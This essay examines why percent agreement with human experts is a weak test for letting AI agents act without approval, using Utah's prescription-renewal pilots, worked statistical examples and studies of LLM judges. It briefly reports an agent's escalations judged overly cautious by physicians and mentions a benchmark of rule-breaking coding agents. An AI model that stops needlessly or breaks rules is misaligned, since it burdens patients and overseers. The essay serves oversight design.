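# Why percent agreement with human experts is a poor test for giving an AI agent autonomy

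## The rule: autonomy once the agent agrees with the experts

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as renewing a prescription, paying an invoice or changing the code of a running website. Organisations often have a person approve each of an agent's actions at first, and later let the agent act alone. An autonomy gate is the rule that sets what evidence an agent must produce before it may act without this approval.

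One simple rule for giving an AI agent autonomy is to have it decide the same cases as human experts and measure their percent agreement, which is the share of cases where the two decisions match. Once that share passes a high threshold, say 98% or 99%, the experts stop reviewing every case. This rule is a weak guide to whether the agent will catch the few cases in which going ahead would do serious harm, although it sounds sensible and has merits.

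*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer has set up an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The fourth level is the approver and the highest is the observer. An autonomy gate usually controls the move from approver to observer. The paper also argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. An agreement rate is evidence about capability, and someone still has to decide whether the agent is capable enough for the kind of work involved.

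### Percent agreement and the two-by-two table

Suppose each case allows two verdicts, "go ahead" and "stop", where stopping includes handing the case to a human. The agent's and the expert's verdicts then form a table with four cells.

| | Expert: stop | Expert: go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: stop** | *a* (both stop) | *b* (needless stop) |
| **Agent: go ahead** | *c* (missed stop) | *d* (both go ahead) |

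Percent agreement is the share of cases on the diagonal that runs from *a* to *d*:

percent agreement = (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

The other two cells are named on the assumption that the expert's verdict is correct. A critical case is one the agent should stop or send to a human, because acting on it would do serious harm. The agent makes a missed stop when it goes ahead with a critical case, and a needless stop when it halts a safe one. The formula uses only the sum of these errors, *b* + *c*, so an agent whose only errors are 100 missed stops gets the same score as one whose only errors are 100 needless stops.

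### Where organisations use the rule

The best-documented example is in Utah, whose Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so companies can test AI products. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology start-up. Doctronic's agent questions a patient who wants to renew a prescription for a chronic condition, checks the record of drugs dispensed, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

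At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title. The exact figure is 99.2%, and it comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not renewals. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. In the same visits, the agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% of the visits the treatment plans aligned although the diagnoses differed. Many of those plans may have suited either diagnosis, or the study may have applied a loose standard of alignment. Either way, a regulator can learn little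 from the figure about whether the agent can spot a renewal that should not go through.

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) described a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts patients and doesn't mention drug classes. Its benchmarks include a "physician concordance rate", which is another term for percent agreement, but it gives no number for that rate.

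Utah did set numerical thresholds in its next pilot, with Legion, a company whose agent renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. The agent can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. After that, review is limited to random monthly samples. This comes close to granting autonomy on agreement alone, although Utah also requires the agent to hand over at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

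On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal, and invited the board to help judge the system by its "AI-to-physician concordance rates" and its escalation figures. They added that reviewers score each disagreement for risk, so the state considers more than the agreement rate.

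Results for the first five months followed in May, and agreement was lower than the earlier 99.2%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agent declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians endorsed 69% of its clinical escalations and called the remaining 31% overly cautious. If the 69% holds for everything the agent declined, overall agreement is about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

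Splitting the disagreements by direction is more useful than looking at the total. Out of every 100 requests, physicians questioned six or seven that the agent wanted to approve, and thought it had been too careful with eight or nine. Any renewals that the agent should have stopped but didn't would be in the first group, though a physician who asks for more information has not necessarily found a dangerous renewal. A second physician reviewed the questioned approvals and mostly sided with the agent, which raises the agreement rate among approvals to 97%. This method can only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the approvals that the first physician had agreed with. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

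State officials found the early data reassuring. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that clinicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with one another, that the agent errs towards caution, and that an independent evaluation had begun. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated no disagreement worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But the absence of serious incidents was partly due to the physicians, who still had to authorise every request.

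The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that concordance rates do not, "standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It also wanted to know whether the agent misses clinically significant issues.

The state had by then identified some of the requests on which such a miss would matter most. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, from the list of about 190 medicines that the agent may renew. For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, it called for the patient to be asked before each refill about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of a bleed in the brain, and recent or planned surgery. A single "yes" would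 send the request to a physician. A patient on apixaban who has begun to bleed internally is clearly a critical case, and none of the figures that Fierce Healthcare reported measures how the agent performs on such patients.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI systems provide care plans and medications without human review.

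Companies face the same choice when an agent writes software, but the evidence on what they do is thinner than in medicine, and much of it comes from the trade press. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, presented a survey that the technology outlet VentureBeat ran in August 2026 among 140 of its readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents or changes go into production (the live systems that customers use) based on automated evaluations alone, and another 24% were building towards this. The combined share of these two groups fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

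The respondents were self-selected, and the July and August groups were different people, so the fall may not hold for companies at large. Their gates also rely on automated tests rather than agreement with experts. One result is still relevant to any gate that relies on a summary score. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% recalled at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb does not report how many releases went well, so the 61% is not a failure rate, but it does show that many of the people who answered had seen this happen.

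### The case for the rule

The agreement rate takes little extra work to measure, because physicians who approve every renewal are already producing the verdicts needed to calculate it. The result is also easy to understand. A legislator, a patient or a hospital manager needs no statistics to follow "physicians agreed with 99 decisions out of 100". Fixing the threshold in advance, at 98% for Legion's agent, also prevents the company from lowering it after seeing the results.

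The rule can also be used where no correct answer is on record, because expert judgement is often the best standard available and sometimes the only one. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, but a renewed prescription has no such clear result. The patient may do well on a drug that a careful physician would have stopped, and harm may take months to appear.

The strongest argument for the rule is probably that society already trusts the experts to make these decisions, so if the agent decides as they do, handing it the work changes only the speed and the price. The human process is also less careful than its defenders suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its memorandum that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve refills from a queue with limited individual review, and that pharmacists in most states may issue some emergency refills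 on dispensing history alone. Delay also does harm, so never granting autonomy would too. The office cited an estimate that links some 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed.

The office qualified the comparison, conceding that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited and that missing information about a patient matters most in long-term illness, the only area the agent works in.

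### Six premises

The fact that an agent matched the experts in 99% of the reviewed cases justifies letting it act alone only if six further premises are also true.

1. **The rate beats what an unskilled agent would score.** Where nearly every request is safe, an agent that approves everything will match the experts nearly every time. (Cohen's kappa, a statistic that counts only agreement beyond chance, is the usual correction.)
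2. **The rate reflects performance on critical cases.** A high overall figure has to mean that the agent also does well on the small group of requests that could injure somebody.
3. **All disagreements are about equally bad.** Percent agreement charges the same for a patient who waits a day for a physician as for a patient who goes on taking a drug that is causing a bleed.
4. **The sample is large enough.** The reviewed cases must be numerous enough to reveal errors that are rare but serious.
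5. **The expert is right.** Matching a mistaken verdict counts as a success, and correcting one counts as an error.
6. **The expert judges independently and by a stable standard.** A physician who sees the agent's recommendation first may simply go along with it, and the same physician may be stricter in January than in June.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the arithmetic, and they can fail even with flawless experts and unlimited data. Premise 4 is about the amount of evidence, and premises 5 and 6 are about the people who supply it.

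The Utah dispute bears on several of these premises. The American College of Physicians questioned premise 2 when it asked whether the agent misses clinically significant issues, and its concern that clinicians place undue trust in automated recommendations bears on premise 6. The state's remark about refill queues supports the argument from parity, because it lowers the standard that the agent has to meet, but it also weakens premise 5, because a clinician who approves refills with little review is a poor authority on which refills were safe.

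### A worked example: four agents and one gate

To test the first three premises, suppose that a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests, of which 100 are critical and 9,900 are safe. Assume for now that the expert is right about every request, stopping the 100 critical ones and approving the rest. Four agents, W, X, Y and Z, decide the same requests.

| Agent | Critical requests stopped | Missed stops | Needless stops | Safe requests let through | Percent agreement |
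|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% |
| X | 20 | 80 | 20 | 9,880 | 99.0% |
| Y | 95 | 5 | 195 | 9,705 | 98.0% |
| Z | 60 | 40 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.6% |

Agent W has no medical skill and approves every renewal request, yet it agrees with the expert 99.0% of the time. Agent X has some skill and catches 20 of the dangerous requests, but it also stops 20 safe ones, so its score is the same as W's. Agent Z never stops a safe request and has the best score of the four agents, but it approves 40 dangerous ones.

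Agent Y, the cautious one, stops 95 of the 100 critical requests and also stops 195 others needlessly. A physician would have to look at all 290, but Y would still spare physicians about 97% of the work.

If the clinic sets its gate at 98.5%, W, X and Z pass and may act alone, but Y fails. That gate allows 150 disagreements in 10,000 requests. Only 100 of the requests are critical, so an agent can miss every one of them and still pass with 50 disagreements to spare. Y goes over the limit because of its needless stops, each of which delays a patient somewhat and takes a few minutes of a physician's time.

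The clinic cannot fix this by changing the threshold. At 99.5%, only Z passes, and it missed 40 stops. At 98.0%, Y passes, but so do the other three agents. Y has the lowest percent agreement, so any threshold that admits Y also admits W, the agent that approves everything.

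## How much agreement arises by chance

The first premise is that the agent's agreement rate beats what an unskilled agent would score. This fails at the clinic in the worked example, where agent W scores 99.0% by approving everything. Measuring how much of a score reflects skill requires an estimate of chance agreement, which is how often two raters would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each rater still gave each verdict as often as usual.

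### From chance agreement to Cohen's kappa

Agent X stops 40 of the 10,000 requests, or 0.4%, and the expert stops 100, or 1%. If X had picked its 40 at random, its verdicts would be unrelated to the expert's, so the probability that both stop a given request would be the product of the two shares, 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004. The probability that both go ahead would be 0.996 × 0.99 = 0.98604. These add up to 0.98608, so X would match the expert on 98.6% of requests by chance. Its actual score of 99.0% is only slightly better.

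In general, if the agent stops a share *s* of the cases and the expert stops a share *t*, chance agreement is

pₑ = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*)

With three or more possible verdicts, there is one such product for each verdict.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the statistic now known as Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

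κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is percent agreement written as a fraction. Agent X's agreement exceeded chance by 0.99 − 0.98608 = 0.00392, out of a possible 1 − 0.98608 = 0.01392, so its kappa is 0.28. A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

| Agent | Requests stopped | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Missed stops |
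|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 | 100 |
| X | 40 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.28 | 80 |
| Y | 290 | 98.0% | 96.2% | 0.48 | 5 |
| Z | 60 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 0.75 | 40 |

Kappa separates W from the other three, which percent agreement could not do at any threshold. A clinic that required a kappa of at least 0.4 would reject W and X and admit Y and Z, even though Z missed eight times as many dangerous requests as Y. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, but it still adds missed stops and needless stops together. Y has many needless stops, so its kappa is much lower than Z's.

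W's kappa is zero because W gives every case the same verdict. Xie points out in *Agree or Disagree?* that kappa is always zero when one rater does this, however often the two raters agree. Xie thinks this is a defect, because two qualified professionals who agree on 90% of cases surely deserve some credit. Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda, whom Xie quotes, had defended the zero on the grounds that either the ratings fail to pick up the differences between patients or there are no differences to pick up. Their defence seems right for an autonomy gate, because W doesn't pick up any differences between patients, and a clinic would want to know that before letting it act alone.

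High agreement can even be worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who sort sentences into two types, one of which makes up 95% of the material. If both people assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the sentences, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

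### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen proposed kappa in response to an earlier statistic, Scott's pi, which he had criticised. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) notes that Francis Galton mentioned something like kappa even earlier, in his 1892 book *Finger Prints*. Pi and kappa use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Scott pooled both raters' verdicts to get one set of proportions, whereas Cohen used each rater's own proportions.

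A still earlier coefficient, S, dates from 1954 and treats all verdicts as equally likely, so with two verdicts chance agreement is always 50%. For two raters who agree on 70 of 100 sentences, Artstein and Poesio calculate an S of 0.40, a pi of 0.341 and a kappa of 0.348. The three are close in that example, but for a clinic's requests the choice between S and kappa matters a great deal. Agent W agrees with the experts far more often than a coin toss would, so its S is 0.98.

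*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like Scott, Krippendorff pools the raters' verdicts to calculate Dₑ. In his simplest example, two observers make a yes-or-no judgement on ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095 because most of their verdicts are "no" and they would often agree by chance. Alpha can handle any number of raters, missing verdicts and small samples. When the verdicts are points on a scale, it can also take the size of a disagreement into account, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

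Xie reports that Krippendorff objects to kappa because he thinks raters in a reliability study should be interchangeable, so their personal leanings should not affect the baseline. That is a fair point about two assistants coding the same interviews, but it has less force for a gate, where the raters are not interchangeable because one is the authority and the other is the candidate. The dispute makes no practical difference in the worked example, where kappa, pi and alpha differ by less than 0.01 for each of the four agents.

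### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

A kappa of 0.75 means little to most readers, so researchers usually describe it with a word. These words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977).

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
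| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no derivation for these bands and called them "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for discussing a single example in their paper on statistical methods. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, each sorted the same patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.

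Other statisticians have since drawn the lines elsewhere. Xie compares three popular scales. Agent Z's 0.75 is "substantial" on the first, "good" on the second, and on the border between "fair to good" and the top band on the third. Xie also cites the statistician Ludbrook, who found that the Landis and Koch scale had no sound theoretical basis and could mislead. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* accepts the scale but objects to choosing a label from it without considering the amount of data. With ten subjects, two raters and two categories, a coefficient of 0.5 is "moderate" on every scale, though the true value could easily be zero. In simulations, this practice sometimes labelled purely random ratings "excellent".

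The labels are still used to compare AI systems with people. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes kappas of 0.41 to 0.72 between language models and a human expert as moderate to substantial. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) sets the threshold for "substantial" at 0.70, so a kappa of 0.67 falls short, although it would qualify under Landis and Koch's threshold of 0.61. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) adapts the bands into proposed thresholds for deciding when a model can replace a human annotator. This is close to a test for granting autonomy, but its cut-offs derive from bands that Landis and Koch chose for convenience in discussing agreement between two neurologists.

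*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook chapter, rightly says that how large kappa should be depends on what the assessment is for. A kappa of 0.75 may be enough for sorting customer feedback, but for agent Z the same kappa comes with 40 dangerous prescriptions.

### A large test on AI judges

AI judges are language models that grade or compare the answers of other models. Developers usually validate them the way Utah validates its prescription agents, by measuring how often they agree with people, so these judges are a good test of how much difference correcting for chance makes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), for example, reviewed a study that found 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

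In the largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a question or declares a tie, every judge's raw agreement with human experts was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the correct answer, and about 10 points on RewardBench, where each pair contains one answer that people preferred and one they rejected.

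Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance. They describe its labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, put chance agreement at about one third, and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. But the formula gives a different result:

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.78

For 85% raw agreement to give a chance-corrected score of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%. If the human labels are balanced across three categories, that is impossible, because chance agreement is exactly one third whatever proportions the judge uses.

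The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different cases. Norman and colleagues' agreement figure excludes every comparison that the humans called a tie. They say they compute kappa against the human label set, and they don't mention excluding ties there. If kappa includes the ties, it covers cases on which AI judges do badly. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, GPT-4.1 declared a tie in 4.25% of single-turn comparisons, far less often than the human voters did.

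Suppose humans call a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest equally between the two answers, while the judge never declares a tie and picks each answer half the time. If the judge matches the humans on 85% of the comparisons they did not call ties, it matches them on 68% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47, close to the value Norman and colleagues report.

Published data show the same pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reported GPT-4's agreement with human experts with and without ties. Without ties, agreement was 85%, against 50% for random judges, which corresponds to a chance-corrected value of 0.70. With ties, it was 66%, against 33% for random judges, which corresponds to 0.49. Comparing the 85% with the 0.49 produces a gap of 36 points, about the size that Norman and colleagues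 found. Roughly half of that gap comes from changing the set of cases, and the rest comes from correcting for chance.

Two other details in their results also fit an explanation based on ties much better than one based on chance, though they don't prove how the authors computed kappa. First, the formula works on RewardBench, which has no ties. With two balanced labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. Second, alpha and kappa are identical for nearly every judge on RewardBench, but alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. With two raters and this much data, alpha is lower only when the raters use the labels in different proportions, as they would if the humans declared ties and the judges hardly ever did.

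One passage in the paper also states incorrectly that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it. If both raters split their verdicts evenly between two labels, chance agreement is 50%, and if both use one label for 99% of cases, it is 98%. The mistake would matter to anyone designing a gate, because it suggests that chance agreement is least of a problem where one verdict is very common, as it is for renewal requests.

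The paper's advice to report a chance-corrected figure next to the raw one is still sound if both cover the same cases. Leaving out ties is like dropping the clinical requests on which physicians were unsure. An organisation that does this will report a higher agreement rate for the same agent, and the dropped requests may be the ones that most needed a physician.

Two of the paper's other findings don't depend on how it handled ties. The first is that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that Doctronic's 99.2% on urgent-care visits would hold for renewals.

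Second, a judge can be highly repeatable and still be biased. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times and swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it changed its verdict in about 19% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and changed its verdict in about 12%. The order of the answers doesn't affect their quality, so these judges were reliably making the same mistakes. Agent W would get a perfect score for repeatability because it would approve the same 10,000 requests every time.

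### Is chance the right baseline?

Not everyone accepts that agreement needs correcting for chance. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) discusses two rheumatologists who examined pairs of X-rays from 46 patients for signs that joint damage had progressed. De Vet and colleagues made up tables of verdicts to match the study's published results. In these tables, the rheumatologists agree on 38 of the 46 patients (82.6%) whether or not they know which X-ray came first. Yet kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they don't. Knowing the order led both doctors to see progression in about 80% of patients instead of 37%, which raised chance agreement from 53% to 69%.

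De Vet and colleagues explain the difference using weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram is small compared with the weight differences between adults but large compared with those between newborn babies, even though the scales are equally accurate in both cases. Percent agreement is an absolute measure, like the half kilogram, while kappa is a relative measure because it compares the raters' errors with how much the patients vary. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would give this patient the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure, such as percent agreement.

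This is a good argument, but it supports the autonomy gate less than it seems to. De Vet and colleagues say that a relative measure is right for judging whether a test can pick out the abnormal cases in a large population, as in screening. An agent that must find the few dangerous requests among thousands of mostly safe ones has a very similar task. Percent agreement gives a patient the likelihood that a physician would have made the same decision, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the agent can tell one patient from another.

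Nor do de Vet and colleagues think that percent agreement is enough. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each verdict. In the notation of the two-by-two table, specific agreement on stopping is

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

and agreement on going ahead has the same form with *d* in place of *a*. For the first set of X-rays, this gives 89% agreement on progression and only 56% on no progression, a weakness that the overall 82.6% conceals.

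Agreement on going ahead is about 99% or higher for all four agents. Agreement on stopping is 0% for W, 29% for X, 49% for Y and 75% for Z. These figures are almost the same as the agents' kappas because, when both raters let nearly every case through, *d* is far larger than the other three cells, and the formula for kappa reduces to the one for specific agreement on stopping. So for this kind of work, the two sides of the dispute recommend measures that give nearly the same number. Z also scores higher than Y on both measures, because both count *b* and *c* equally.

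Statisticians had mostly argued about these coefficients with algebra and invented tables, since nobody knows the true reliability of real raters. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) posed a more radical challenge in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, using an experiment in which they could work out the true reliability. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. People who guess between the two longest bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong agreements to estimate how much agreement was luck. They subtracted this from percent agreement and called the remainder the true reliability. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments. The sessions differed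 in the number of categories, the difficulty and how lopsided the correct answers were.

Percent agreement predicted true reliability better than any of the six corrected coefficients. It accounted for 84% of the variation between sessions, against 31% for pi, kappa and alpha. Percent agreement was too high by 13 points on average (68.5% against a true 55.5%), but kappa was too low by about 31 points because its formula put chance agreement at 57%, when it actually averaged 13%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual correction treats raters as if they guessed on purpose whenever they could, although real raters guess only when they can't tell. Chance agreement should therefore depend on how hard the task is, which the standard formulas ignore.

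Their result undermines the idea that kappa recovers the "real" agreement between two people. But the experiment favours percent agreement somewhat, because it defines true reliability as percent agreement minus a correction. The raters also knew nothing about how often each answer would be correct, so none could do well by always giving the common one, which is the behaviour that matters most for a gate. A physician who reviews renewals knows that most are safe, and a developer can build the same expectation into an agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and suggest studying them.

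The sessions most like clinical practice were those in which 99% of the items had the same correct answer. True reliability there averaged 0.56 and kappa only 0.04, which Zhao and colleagues count as a failure of kappa. But percent agreement was 69%, so the raters disagreed on about 31 items in 100. If there are only two possible answers, one rater gave the rare answer in each disagreement. That answer was correct for only 1 item in 100, so nearly all of the rare answers were mistakes. The near-zero kappa is therefore a fair summary of how far anyone could rely on the raters when they gave the rare answer, even though it is a poor summary of how well they judged bars in general.

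The same thing happens with AI judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, found high raw agreement between the judges and humans, but kappas near or below zero for rare kinds of violation.

The coefficients that did best after percent agreement in the bar experiment were Gwet's AC1, a newer alternative to kappa, and S, whose coin-toss baseline gives agent W a score of 0.98. A coefficient can thus estimate well how often honest raters guess and still be useless for catching an agent that never looks at the request. A gate has to catch such an agent, so the relevant baseline is the score an agent can get while ignoring the request.

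### Using the baseline in a gate

An organisation can show that baseline without calculating a coefficient, by publishing the expert's approval rate next to the agent's agreement rate. An agent that approves everything agrees with the expert exactly as often as the expert approves. At the clinic, both rates are 99.0% for agent W, so W agrees with the expert no more often than an agent that approves everything would.

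The results Fierce Healthcare reported from Utah's Doctronic pilot are better on this test. Under the assumption used to estimate overall agreement at about 85%, physicians would have approved about 74% of all requests, so an agent that approved everything would have matched them only that often. Chance agreement was about 61%, which gives a kappa of about 0.61. If the physicians made their decisions independently, the agent was clearly doing more than approving every request, and the first premise holds.

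How hard it is to meet Legion's thresholds of 98% and 99% agreement on psychiatric renewals depends on how often physicians would turn down a request, which the thresholds don't account for. An agent that approves everything would score about 90% and fail if physicians would turn down one request in ten, but it would score about 99.5% and probably pass both stages if they would turn down one in 200.

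But a high kappa shows only that the agent can tell which requests experts stop and which they approve, and experts stop requests for many reasons. Suppose the clinic's expert stops the same 100 critical requests and also sends back 2,000 others because the paperwork is incomplete. An agent that catches all 2,000 incomplete forms but approves all 100 critical requests would miss every request that could seriously harm a patient, yet it would agree with the expert 99% of the time. An agent that approved everything would now agree only 79% of the time. The first agent's kappa would be 0.97, which Landis and Koch would call almost perfect.

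## When the cases that matter are rare

The second premise is that a high agreement rate reflects good performance on critical cases. That depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are critical. In the worked example, the clinic's prevalence is 1%.

Two figures describe how an agent does on each kind of case. Sensitivity is the share of critical cases that the agent stops, or *a* / (*a* + *c*) in the notation of the two-by-two table. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it lets through, or *d* / (*b* + *d*). If the expert is always right, percent agreement is a weighted average of the two:

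percent agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At the clinic, percent agreement gives sensitivity a weight of 1% and specificity a weight of 99%. An agent that improved from catching none of the critical requests to catching all of them would gain one percentage point of agreement. It would lose that point by needlessly stopping about 1% of the safe requests.

A strict enough threshold can still guarantee good performance on critical cases. At worst, every disagreement is a missed stop, so

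sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − percent agreement) / prevalence

If 20% of cases are critical, an agent with 98% agreement must be catching at least 90% of them. If 1% are critical, an agent with 99% agreement could miss every one, and the clinic would have to require 99.9% agreement to be sure that the agent catches at least 90%. If one request in 1,000 is critical, the clinic would have to require 99.99%. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable where critical cases are common but fails where they are rare, as they probably are among routine renewals.

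### Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction when one verdict dominates, but statisticians have been bothered for decades by how it behaves in exactly that situation. *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described two paradoxes, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) used them to compare kappa with other measures of agreement. Each row in the table below is a pair of raters who both rated the same 100 patients yes or no.

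| Pair of raters | Both yes | Only rater 1 yes | Only rater 2 yes | Both no | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly yes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Similar leanings | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| Different leanings | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

One paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa. Both pairs agree on 85 patients, but kappa is 0.70 for the even-split pair and 0.32 for the mostly-yes pair. As with the rheumatologists' X-rays, the difference comes from chance agreement.

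The other paradox concerns the two pairs of raters that agree on 60 patients. The raters in one pair have similar leanings and say yes to 60 and 70 patients. Those in the other pair say yes to 60 and 30, yet their kappa is twice as high. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, works through both tables and argues that most researchers would expect the opposite, since raters who give each verdict about equally often seem more alike. Kappa is higher for the raters with different leanings because they are less likely to agree by chance.

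This result makes more sense if rater 1 is the expert, rater 2 is an agent, and yes means stop. The agent with similar leanings stops 75% of the cases that the expert stops (45 of 60), but it also stops 62.5% of those that the expert approves (25 of 40), so it barely tells them apart. The agent with different leanings stops 42% of the cases that the expert stops and only 12.5% of those that the expert approves. Its kappa is higher because it tells the cases apart better. But it misses 35 of the 60 cases that the expert stops, while the other agent misses 15, so a clinic worried about dangerous prescriptions might still choose the agent with the lower kappa.

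### Is it a defect that kappa depends on prevalence?

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that the many critics who treat kappa's dependence on prevalence as a flaw exaggerate the problem, because any reasonable measure must take prevalence into account. If two raters each say yes to 90% of patients, they can disagree on at most 20%, so 80% agreement is the worst possible result. The same 80% is respectable if each rater says yes to half the patients, because they could then have disagreed on all of them.

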